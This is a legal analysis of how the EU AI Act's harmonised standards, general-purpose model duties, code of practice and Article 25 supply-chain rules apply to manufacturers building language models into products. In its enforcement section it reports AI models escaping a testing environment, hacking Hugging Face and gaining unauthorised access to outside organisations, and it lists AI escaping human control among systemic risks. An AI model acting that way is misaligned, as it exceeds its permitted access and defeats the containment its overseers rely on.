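Even the coverage that Annex ZA claims is open to legal doubt. Under Article 40(1), a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which ends at Article 15. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3, which sets out companies' duties. On a literal reading, EN 18286 therefore gives a presumption of conformity only for the first sentence of Article 11(1), and none for quality management, the standard's subject.

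The drafters' wording supports that reading. The draft says the Act's essential requirements are those in Section 2, yet Annex ZA lists Article 17 in a column headed "Essential Requirements". The Commission was more careful in its request, which described a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15 and separately mentioned Article 17 as something the standards should specify.

The literal reading, that the presumption does not cover Article 17, seems stronger because the Commission cannot widen by citation a presumption that the legislature limited. The legislature can also extend a presumption expressly, as it did in Article 8 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which applies the presumption to requirements on quality management systems. The main argument against the literal reading is that the Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited it, which would achieve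 very little if the citation had no effect on Article 17. An authority may well prefer to give the citation the effect everyone expected.

The presumption of conformity would make only a modest difference in an ordinary inspection, because a boiler company that follows EN 18286 will have extensive procedures and records that few authorities would dismiss. It matters more when an authority disputes whether the company's system is adequate, since without the presumption, following EN 18286 is only good evidence that it is.

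### Who sets the numbers

The later version of the lawn mower standard set a minimum distance. The draft of EN 18286 leaves the figures to the company, whose test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results. If one toy company allowed its car to fail to detect one wall in a thousand, and another allowed one in a hundred thousand, both would have set a limit. An assessor could object that the looser limit does not suit a car for small children, since tests must be appropriate to the product's purpose, but the draft has no figure to support the objection.

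The forthcoming accuracy standard may not supply one. The Commission wants its standards to contain "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. For accuracy, it asks for a standard under which providers choose their own metrics and levels, declare them and measure them reliably. It wants metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". JTC 21 could fulfil that request and still let the toy company decide what miss rate is acceptable.

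Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing draft standards, however, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has one clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission cited it anyway, presumably because Article 17 itself requires companies to manage their resources. That exception is reasonable for a quality management standard but would be harder to defend in a standard on accuracy.

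A process standard does give an authority evidence. The toy company has to write down its limit, test against it and keep the results. If those results show that the car missed one wall in fifty when the limit was one in a thousand, and the company sold it anyway, the authority hardly needs to run its own test. The records help the authority much less if the company chose a lax limit and met it.

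Bisconti and Galisai's point that no single error rate suits every sector explains why JTC 21 writes about methods. Bisconti is not neutral, since StandICT.eu lists Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi as a chair in connection with the transparency draft. The point is sound, but it is not an argument against setting an error rate for ride-on cars. The Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors and requires the AI standards to be consistent with existing product standards. A toy safety committee knows how heavy these cars are and how fast they go. It could specify the obstacle, the lighting, the speed and the number of permitted failures, and use JTC 21's method of counting failures.

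JTC 21's programme includes more specific drafts, but they divide the field by technology. One covers methods for evaluating computer vision, which the car uses to detect a wall, and another covers natural language processing, which the boiler uses to process its owner's requests. These drafts may well make results from different companies comparable.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into this plan. The programme set out in the enquiry draft lists no evaluation standard specifically for generative models. The language standard should help with some of what the boiler's control panel does. But people can ask the panel for the same thing in endless ways, and a model that answers one wording correctly may fail on another. That is a robustness problem, and JTC 21's separate project on robustness is only four months old. Its drafters may also have little settled practice to draw on. The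 request defines the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage, and much of the testing of large language models is arguably still at that stage. Until a robustness standard arrives, the boiler company has to devise its own tests and argue for them.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

If a clause in a standard lets companies set their own limits, it matters who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public cannot see whom the experts work for. The complaint was against the Commission, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. The organisation relied on the *James Elliott* judgment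 to argue that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, people should be able to see how they are made. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 with a letter that put detailed questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026) and disputed the charge of dominance. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also pointed out that Small Business Standards, which represents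 smaller companies, leads the group responsible for the quality management standard, and that the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for part of this work. It gives Small Business Standards an average of €1.65 million a year, and the trade unions €366,000, for standardisation across all fields.

The headcount has limits as evidence. The results are on a platform that requires a personal login, and the Commission holds no official statistics. The "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the complainant wants to know whether they do. The number of experts in a group also does not show who has the time to write the text.

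The Commission argued that it could not treat JTC 21 like one of its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude engineers from companies that sell AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work needs. That is a good reason to let these engineers take part, but it does not explain why their identities are kept from the public, since an engineer can declare an employer and still participate. At present, the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

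The Commission said it must refuse to disclose minutes and drafts because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court of Justice's ruling on free access does not apply before then. This legal distinction is defensible, but in practice it means the right of access begins only when the text is already final.

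The Commission and the standards bodies both answer that anyone can comment during the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC say they have gone further than usual for AI, with a public website, an online discussion group and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is a real safeguard, and the Greek standards body put the entire draft of EN 18286 online. Readers of that draft could see that companies choose their own test limits, but they could not see who had proposed this.

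The October 2025 measures weaken this safeguard. When a draft skips the formal vote after a positive enquiry, CEN-CENELEC will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start work on immediately after publication. A commenter could convince everyone that a draft has a serious flaw, and the Commission could still receive the flawed version for citation. The Commission could refuse to cite it or restrict the citation, but either would make companies wait longer for the presumption they need. CEN and CENELEC call the arrangement exceptional and temporary.

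The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can decline the request because the Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders. The request came six weeks after EN 18286 was cited, too late to affect how that standard was written. The accuracy and robustness projects are at a much earlier stage, so the public could still learn who is proposing the tests before the Commission gives them legal effect.

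## What the model's own provider must show

JTC 21 writes its standards for companies that sell finished AI systems, such as the boiler manufacturer. The company that trained the language model has its own duties, which began to apply in August 2025. For most models, these duties mainly concern documentation. The law requires safety tests only for the most capable models, and those tests cover dangers that have little to do with boilers or hospital equipment.

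### Two sets of documents

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the content it used for training, and give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their systems.

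The boiler company benefits mainly from the information for integrators. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum this information must include, though some items are required only "where applicable".

| What the model provider must supply | What the boiler company learns from it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Whether the provider had anything like a heating control in mind |
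| Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider forbids the planned use |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is, and whether the company can run it itself or must connect to the provider's servers |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | How it can exchange data with sensors and controls |
| Versions of relevant software | Which software the company must install and keep track of |
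| Architecture and number of parameters | The model's general design and size, and so roughly how much computing power it needs |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the model accepts speech and images or only text |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | How much conversation or sensor history the model can take in at once |
| Licence | Whether the company may modify the model and sell it inside a product |
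| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | What the company needs to connect the model |
| Type, origin and preparation of the data for training, testing and validation | Whether the model is likely to have seen technical manuals, or text in the customers' languages |

With this information, an engineer could connect the model to the boiler but could not tell how often the model makes mistakes. The evaluation results go in the file for the authorities. Annex XII mentions testing but requires information only about the test data, not about how the model performed.

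The boiler company can argue that it is entitled to more. Article 53 also requires the information to give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Since Annex XII is a minimum, a provider could supply every item on its list and still break the law if the boiler company had no way to judge the model's limitations. This is the better reading, because otherwise the requirement would add nothing to the list.

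Model providers can reply that the Act protects their trade secrets, and that they cannot describe a model's limitations in a use they have never seen. The second objection is harder to answer, because a provider can report how often its model misreads numbers in test questions but does not know what happens in a particular boiler when the misread number is a flue temperature.

Article 53 is also narrower than the recital that explains it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, integrators need to understand a model to fulfil their obligations "under this or other regulations", but the article mentions only obligations under the AI Act. A machine builder's AI duties will come from machinery law, so the builder has to rely on the more general right to a good understanding of the model.

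Open-source models are a partial exception. A provider need not produce the technical documentation or the information for integrators if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced), its architecture and information on its use. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. A boiler company that downloads a model covered by the exception can test it freely, but Article 53 does not oblige anyone to answer the company's questions. The Act's separate rule on written agreements between suppliers and integrators may fill some of that gap.

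A boiler company might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example on its own service records. Doing so would rarely give the company the model provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become its provider only in exceptional cases.

### Tests for large-scale danger

The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to classify a model as posing systemic risk, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

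Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The definition of systemic risk determines what evaluators test for. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, manipulation of people, harm to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control.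 An evaluator might therefore test whether the model gives a novice useful help with a nerve agent, whether it can break into a protected network, or whether it tries to evade the people supervising it.

If a medical device built on the same model read chest scans and missed one tumour in twenty, none of those tests would reveal the problem. They check for abilities that the model should not have or should not use, whereas the device fails because the model lacks a necessary ability. A weaker model could even do better on the weapons test, because it is worse at chemistry, while missing more tumours. The evaluator also tests the model without the device maker's instructions, scanner or patients.

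Missed diagnoses could arguably fall under Article 55. The definition of systemic risk mentions harm to public health, and if a thousand devices share one model, they may all miss the same cases. However, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a small, old model can also miss a tumour. The Commission might still be able to read the definition more broadly. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act has turned systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category.

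The code of practice for these models leaves responsibility for harms in particular uses largely to integrators. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the third draft moved infringements of fundamental rights out of the core list of systemic risks. The drafters explained that general-purpose models have many uses their developers don't directly know about, so the companies building those applications should be responsible for them. Human rights groups objected, and the final code was meant as a compromise but still left fundamental rights off the core list. By the same reasoning, if a medical device built on such a model missed a tumour, the device maker would be responsible.

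Some of the Article 55 duties help integrators. An attacker who tampered with a model on the provider's servers could affect every product connected to it, so the duty to secure the model also protects the boiler. Incident reports are less useful to the boiler company because they go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and Article 55 does not require the provider to warn its customers.

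### What a signature on the code is worth

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how model providers can meet these duties. The Commission published the final version in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documents for authorities and integrators, including the Annex XII information. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

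The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had said it would not sign. This code is separate from a newer one on labelling AI-generated content, which has more than 180 signatories.

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. The legal basis is Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

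Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". If the boiler company follows a cited standard, an authority has to prove that the boiler breaks the law. A model provider that follows the code has an accepted way of making its case, but the Commission can find that case inadequate without first rebutting a presumption.

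The difference may be smaller in practice than it sounds. The Commission must publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate, and it alone enforces model providers' duties. It could hardly fine a company for faithfully following measures it had called adequate. A national authority inspecting the boiler has no such reason to defer to the code, which doesn't cover boilers.

The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved code of practice", which leaves some doubt about what counts as approval. The sensible reading, which Recital 41 supports, is that providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

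EN 18286 requires the boiler company to have criteria for choosing a supplier, and the provider's signature is a reasonable one. It shows that the provider has committed to a known form of documentation, but not that the model suits a boiler.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and *Article 101* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

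The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

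According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office sent requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Two incidents from the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

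Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act regulates models on the EU market, so it may not cover tests a company runs on a model it has not yet released. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

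A recall would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. If the Commission withdrew the model in the boiler's control panel, the boiler company would have to find another model, test it and perhaps repeat its conformity assessment. The Commission has not yet publicly ordered a withdrawal or fined a model provider.

The AI Office has opened a dedicated channel where companies that build systems on general-purpose models can report the model's provider, EUbusiness notes. A boiler company that receives a thin or outdated Annex XII package can use it. It is unclear how quickly the company would get an answer, since public accounts of the AI Office's first requests centre on security, safety and copyright, and hardly mention what integrators receive.

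The rules may not yet be enforceable against some older models. Under the original timetable, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time, enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. A manufacturer that chose its model early and has kept it for stability may have a supplier that has not yet had to write the documentation.

### No standard for models yet

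The Act allows for a harmonised standard for models, which would carry a presumption of conformity and be stronger than the code. Article 40(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, requires the Commission to request standards for model providers' duties "as applicable", but the Commission has announced no such request. The standards now in development focus on high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

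The delay is deliberate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to see how the code worked before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Lawmakers did not press it to go faster in 2026. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but these are meant to help companies comply with the high-risk rules and product law together, and do not concern model providers' duties.

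The Commission can write common specifications for models too, but only if a request to the standards bodies has failed. It has made no such request for models, so it cannot use common specifications to avoid the delay.

If a standard does arrive, the wording of Article 53(4) could cause a problem. Providers may rely on the code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the presumption of conformity starts only when the standard is later cited in the Official Journal. Read literally, the Act would leave signatories with neither the code nor the presumption between those dates. It makes more sense to read "published" as referring to the citation in the Official Journal, though the Act doesn't specify this.

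### Whether to test the model once for everyone

The main argument for a standard is that it would avoid much duplicated work. Thousands of integrators may build products on the same model, and each has to test whether the model invents figures, ignores instructions or changes its answer when someone rewords a question. The provider could run these tests once, with full access to the model and far more computing power. Small manufacturers would gain most, because they can least afford to run the tests themselves.

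Gas appliance law does something similar for components. A company that makes gas valves has them assessed separately and supplies them with a declaration of conformity and instructions for building them into an appliance. The boiler manufacturer relies on that assessment, although the whole boiler must still be assessed. This is possible because a valve has one function, and its manufacturer can state the pressures and temperatures at which it will work. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a language model, which may have to handle any sentence a customer types.

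The methods for testing models are also immature. OpenAI's escaped agent is some evidence of this, since the company could not reliably contain its own model during testing. The escape is better evidence about containment than about measurement, but a standard for the most capable models would have to cover both. Standards also take years to write, and Bertuzzi notes that advances in the technology could make a standard for models less relevant. A presumption based on an outdated test would be worse than no presumption, because the Commission would have to prove that a model was dangerous even though its provider had passed the test.

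The presumption could also give hospitals false assurance. A purchasing department that has not read Article 40 could easily take the statement that a model "conforms to a European standard" as a claim about the device it is buying, when the test was about whether the model would help with weapons. The law would not support that reading, because the presumption would cover only the model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55.

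The same limit weakens the argument for a standard, since even a perfect one would give the boiler company no presumption for its own product. The company could reuse the test results, but it needs access to them in a form it can compare with those of other models. A presumption does not make the results better evidence.

It would therefore be better to start with the documentation. A standard could specify which tests a provider reports, on which version of the model, how it counts failures and when it must issue new results. If the provider followed the standard, the Commission would presume only that its documentation was adequate. An error in that presumption would do far less harm than wrongly presuming that the model is safe. Article 40(1) allows this because the presumption applies only to what the standard covers. The Commission could request a standard on the information for integrators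 now and leave the evaluation of systemic risks to the code until the methods have settled.

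## How duties pass to the firm that builds the model into a product

A boiler company that connects a language model to its burner controls becomes the provider of a new AI system, even if it does not change the model.

Article 25 of the AI Act covers cases in which a company takes over a system that someone else has already marketed, or sells someone else's system inside its own product. It determines which company then has the provider's duties and what help the other must give. The 2026 amendment changed the rules on help but not the rules on who becomes the provider.

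### How a company becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces with the amendments marked, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- **Rebranding:** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, as a retailer might with another company's software for sorting job applications.
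- **Substantial modification:** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that was assessed. The system must still be high-risk afterwards.
- **Changed purpose:** It gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up an ordinary chat assistant to rank job applicants would probably be doing this.

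The rebranding rule is "without prejudice" to contracts that allocate the duties differently, so the retailer and the software company can agree that the software company keeps them. Companies that modify or repurpose a system cannot use a contract to leave the duties with the original provider.

Under Article 25(3), a product manufacturer can become the provider of an AI system without modifying it. Suppose a boiler company buys a finished combustion controller with AI inside and sells it as part of a boiler under its own name. The company is then the provider of the controller's AI system. The same applies if it adds the system under its own name after selling the boiler.

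This rule covers only products in Section A of Annex I. Article 25 does not apply to Section B products, and it is not on the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. A machine builder therefore cannot use Article 25 to get help from a supplier.

A model company may replace the model in a boiler that is already installed. If nobody planned for the change and it affects the boiler's compliance, it looks like a substantial modification by a "third party". The model company would then replace the boiler company as the provider of the boiler's AI system. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since Article 25(3) makes the manufacturer responsible for AI sold under its name, and the boiler company chose to depend on a model that another company can change. But the boiler company could still rely on the wording to argue that it is no longer the provider,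 so a model company that wants to avoid the dispute has a reason to announce changes in advance.

### What the amendment changed

| Rule | 2024 text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who becomes the provider, Article 25(1) and (3) | Rebranding, substantial modification, changed purpose; product manufacturers | Unchanged |
| Help from the initial provider, Article 25(2) | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, with three kinds of help now named |
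| Opt-out from Article 25(2) | Mentions release from handing over documentation | Also mentions release from cooperating |
| Suppliers that need a written agreement, Article 25(4) | Suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | Suppliers of AI models added |
| EU-level fines, Article 99(4) | Article 25 not listed | Article 25(2) and (4) listed |

Article 25(2) now requires the initial provider to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the new provider meets its obligations. The initial provider must also disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. It owes these only where they are relevant to the new provider's compliance. The list is still an improvement, because a company can no longer dispute whether "necessary information" includes the ways its system is known to fail.

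However, Article 25(2) helps only a company that takes over an AI *system*. If the boiler company connects a bare language model to its own controls, nobody has marketed that system before, so there is no initial provider to ask. The company has to rely on the Annex XII information and on a written agreement under Article 25(4).

### How the opt-out separates duties from information

Article 25(2) does not apply if the initial provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception can matter only when a company changes a system's purpose, because the other two cases in Article 25(1), rebranding and substantial modification, involve systems that are already high-risk.

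Suppose a software company sells a general chat assistant, built on another company's model, and its terms rule out high-risk uses. A recruitment firm sets the assistant up to rank applicants anyway. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must assess the risks, show an appropriate level of accuracy and write the technical documentation. All of this requires knowing how the assistant fails, but the software company may lawfully refuse to tell it. The Annex XII information does not help much, because the model company prepared it for companies that integrate the model, in this case the software company.

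The opt-out is reasonable in a case like this because the recruitment firm ignored a clear warning. If suppliers had to prepare for high-risk uses they had ruled out, every maker of an ordinary assistant would need documentation for hospitals and employers. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, warns against turning high-risk duties into general requirements in this way.

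The opt-out becomes a problem if every supplier uses it. Suppliers can easily opt out by adding a sentence to their terms, and the amendment has given them more reason to do so, because those that don't must now provide the listed help and can be fined if they fail to. A cautious legal department would exclude high-risk uses even where the sales department would welcome them. Companies that want to build high-risk products would then have fewer suppliers to choose from, or would build on excluded systems and test them without help.

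Much therefore depends on what "clearly specified" means. When classifying AI systems, the European Commission already proposes to disregard disclaimers that contradict the supplier's marketing. Treating the opt-out the same way would make sense. A supplier that advertises its success with recruiters could then not rely on a line in its terms to opt out. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and could settle the point there.

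The opt-out is also badly drafted. It makes all of "this paragraph" inapplicable, including the sentence that ends the initial provider's role. On a literal reading, a software company that opted out would still be a provider of the system that the recruitment firm had repurposed. The rest of the opt-out concerns only cooperation and documents, so the sensible reading is that it removes only those duties.

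### The written agreement

Article 25(4) applies to a wider range of suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs "to fully comply" with the Act. Because "AI model" has been added to the list of supplies, neither party can avoid this duty by arguing that a model is not a component or a tool.

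Article 25(4) has no opt-out. A supplier that rules out high-risk use can therefore avoid the duties in Article 25(2) but, as Article 25(4) is worded, may still have to make an agreement with a company that builds its assistant into a boiler. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to exclude such uses under Article 25(4) too, unless their conduct shows that they knew of the use and accepted it. That would be a reasonable rule, but the legislature amended both paragraphs in 2026 and put an opt-out only in Article 25(2).

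Suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement requirement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source language model may therefore not have to prepare Annex XII information but still have to sign an agreement with each company that builds the model into a high-risk system. This is hard to do because the developer may not know who has downloaded the model. But no other provision obliges anyone to answer the boiler company's questions about such a model.

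A breach of Article 25(2) or (4) now carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the limit is the lower of the two.

The new fine can fall on the boiler company as well as on suppliers. Article 25(4) places the duty to sign an agreement on both the boiler company and the model company, so if the model company refuses, the boiler company is technically in breach too. An authority could hardly justify fining a company that had asked and been refused, but the boiler company would be wise to keep the correspondence. Some suppliers may escape the fine because it applies to "providers and operators", and a company that supplies only a web search service or a dataset may be neither.

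The Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 25 belongs to the chapter on high-risk systems. So a national authority would presumably have to pursue the fine against the model company, which might be headquartered on another continent, over a contract with a local manufacturer.

Article 25 starts to apply on the same day as the high-risk requirements, which for boilers and toys is in August 2028. A boiler company that wants a compliant new model on sale by then must finish testing months earlier, before suppliers have any duty under Article 25 to help.

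### Buying on standard online terms

Most small manufacturers will open an account with a model company, accept its terms without negotiating and use the model over the internet. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with certain contents but does not require the parties to negotiate it, so a supplier could add a standard supplement for high-risk customers to its ordinary terms. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary template contract terms, free of charge. The paragraph that gives it this power still lists only tools, services, components and processes, because the amendment added "AI model" only to the duty to have a written agreement. The AI Office will probably treat models as components.

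Many integrators have no contract with the company that made the model. Cloud companies host models from several developers, and Schnurr explains that an integrator who uses one of these hosts has a contract with the host and possibly with nobody further up the supply chain. The model company may not know that the boiler exists. The chain is longer for AI agents, since one agent can combine several models and call outside web services while it runs. The providers of those services may never learn that their services are part of a high-risk system.

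Schnurr compares two ways of passing on information. In a bilateral arrangement, the boiler company would sign an agreement with every supplier, including the model company. In a sequential one, it would sign only with the host, which would get what it needs from the model company. Schnurr acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) suggests the bilateral arrangement, but prefers the sequential one because nobody can sign a contract with a company they cannot identify. Schnurr would therefore limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator concerning the high-risk system.

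That is more workable, but it disadvantages the integrator. The host can pass on only the information it has, and Article 25(4) does not oblige the model company to tell the host anything. If the host's contract with the model company does not cover error rates, the integrator gets no information about them through the chain. Schnurr accepts that the Commission would need to give guidance on these upstream links. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft hosts other companies' models in its cloud, so it has an interest in how far a supplier's duties extend.

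The terms Schnurr suggests for an agreement would be useful to an integrator of any size. The agreement would state the model's average performance, how much it varies, what makes it worse and how the supplier measured it. After sale, the supplier would report significant changes, security weaknesses and serious incidents, including incidents in other companies' products that use the same model. The agreement would also cover event logs, because a company that reaches a model over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

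Schnurr proposes that suppliers need only publish general information online, labelled with the version it describes, and that they share performance data under confidentiality agreements. The most sensitive material could go to a trusted third party that checks it and reports to the integrator. A supplier could refuse to provide information that the integrator did not need for a specific duty under the Act, and the integrator could ask for more where the model has more influence on the product's risks. For example, a company that uses a model to adjust combustion could ask for far more than one that uses a model to answer questions about heating times.

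Model companies will often cite trade secrets in response to such requests. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets against paragraphs 2 and 3, but not against paragraph 4, which requires the written agreement. This looks like an oversight, especially since paragraph 3 contains no duty to disclose anything. A recital says that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, and a court would probably take it into account, but a supplier cannot refuse simply by citing Article 25(5).

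An integrator buying on standard terms can therefore get a valid agreement if the supplier chooses to offer one, but it can do little to make the supplier offer it. The Act supplies no default terms if the contract leaves them out, and a fine against the supplier would not give the boiler company the missing test results. The integrator's best leverage is to choose a supplier that offers the supplement. Schnurr reports that integrators are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties, so some suppliers may find the supplement worth advertising.

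### When the integrator becomes a model provider too

An integrator that changes the model can take on the duties of a model provider as well as those for its system. The Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company in principle becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

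A third of the original training compute is a great deal. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a third of the compute means about a third as much data. If the original model learned from nine trillion words, the boiler company would have to train it on about three trillion more, far more than its service records contain. The European Commission (2025) concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

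If the company does not know how much compute the original model took to train and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. This fallback can be much stricter. For example, if a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a company that knows this figure can use up to 3 × 10²⁴ operations before it reaches the threshold. A company that has no way of knowing reaches it at about 3.3 × 10²², roughly a ninetieth of that amount. Annex XII does not require the model company to disclose its training compute, so withholding this figure can bring its customers closer to becoming model providers.

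Even the stricter threshold is high. By the usual estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment, so a company would have to train a ten-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion fragments to reach it.

A company that exceeds the threshold must document only its own modification and the data it used to make it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and carry out the evaluations that Article 55 requires. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change those risks.

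Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls for further guidance on when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. The criteria could include how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether the company has repurposed it for a high-risk use. A change in behaviour is more relevant than the amount of compute used, which doesn't show how much the fine-tuning affected the model. For example, a brief round of fine-tuning on badly labelled service records could make a model worse at reading flue temperatures. But a company can calculate its compute before it starts, whereas there is no agreed way to measure a change in behaviour. The Commission's compute threshold is also only indicative, so a small modification with drastic effects could still make the company a provider. A test based on high-risk use would add little for the boiler company, which already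 has the full set of duties for its system.

The high threshold matters more for companies in the middle of the chain. A specialist might fine-tune a language model for heating engineers and sell it to boiler companies. If it uses far less than a third of the original training compute, it is not a model provider and has no duty under Article 53 to document its changes. The original developer's documents describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. But Article 25(4) includes the words "AI model", so the specialist, as the supplier of a model, owes its customers a written agreement however much compute it used.

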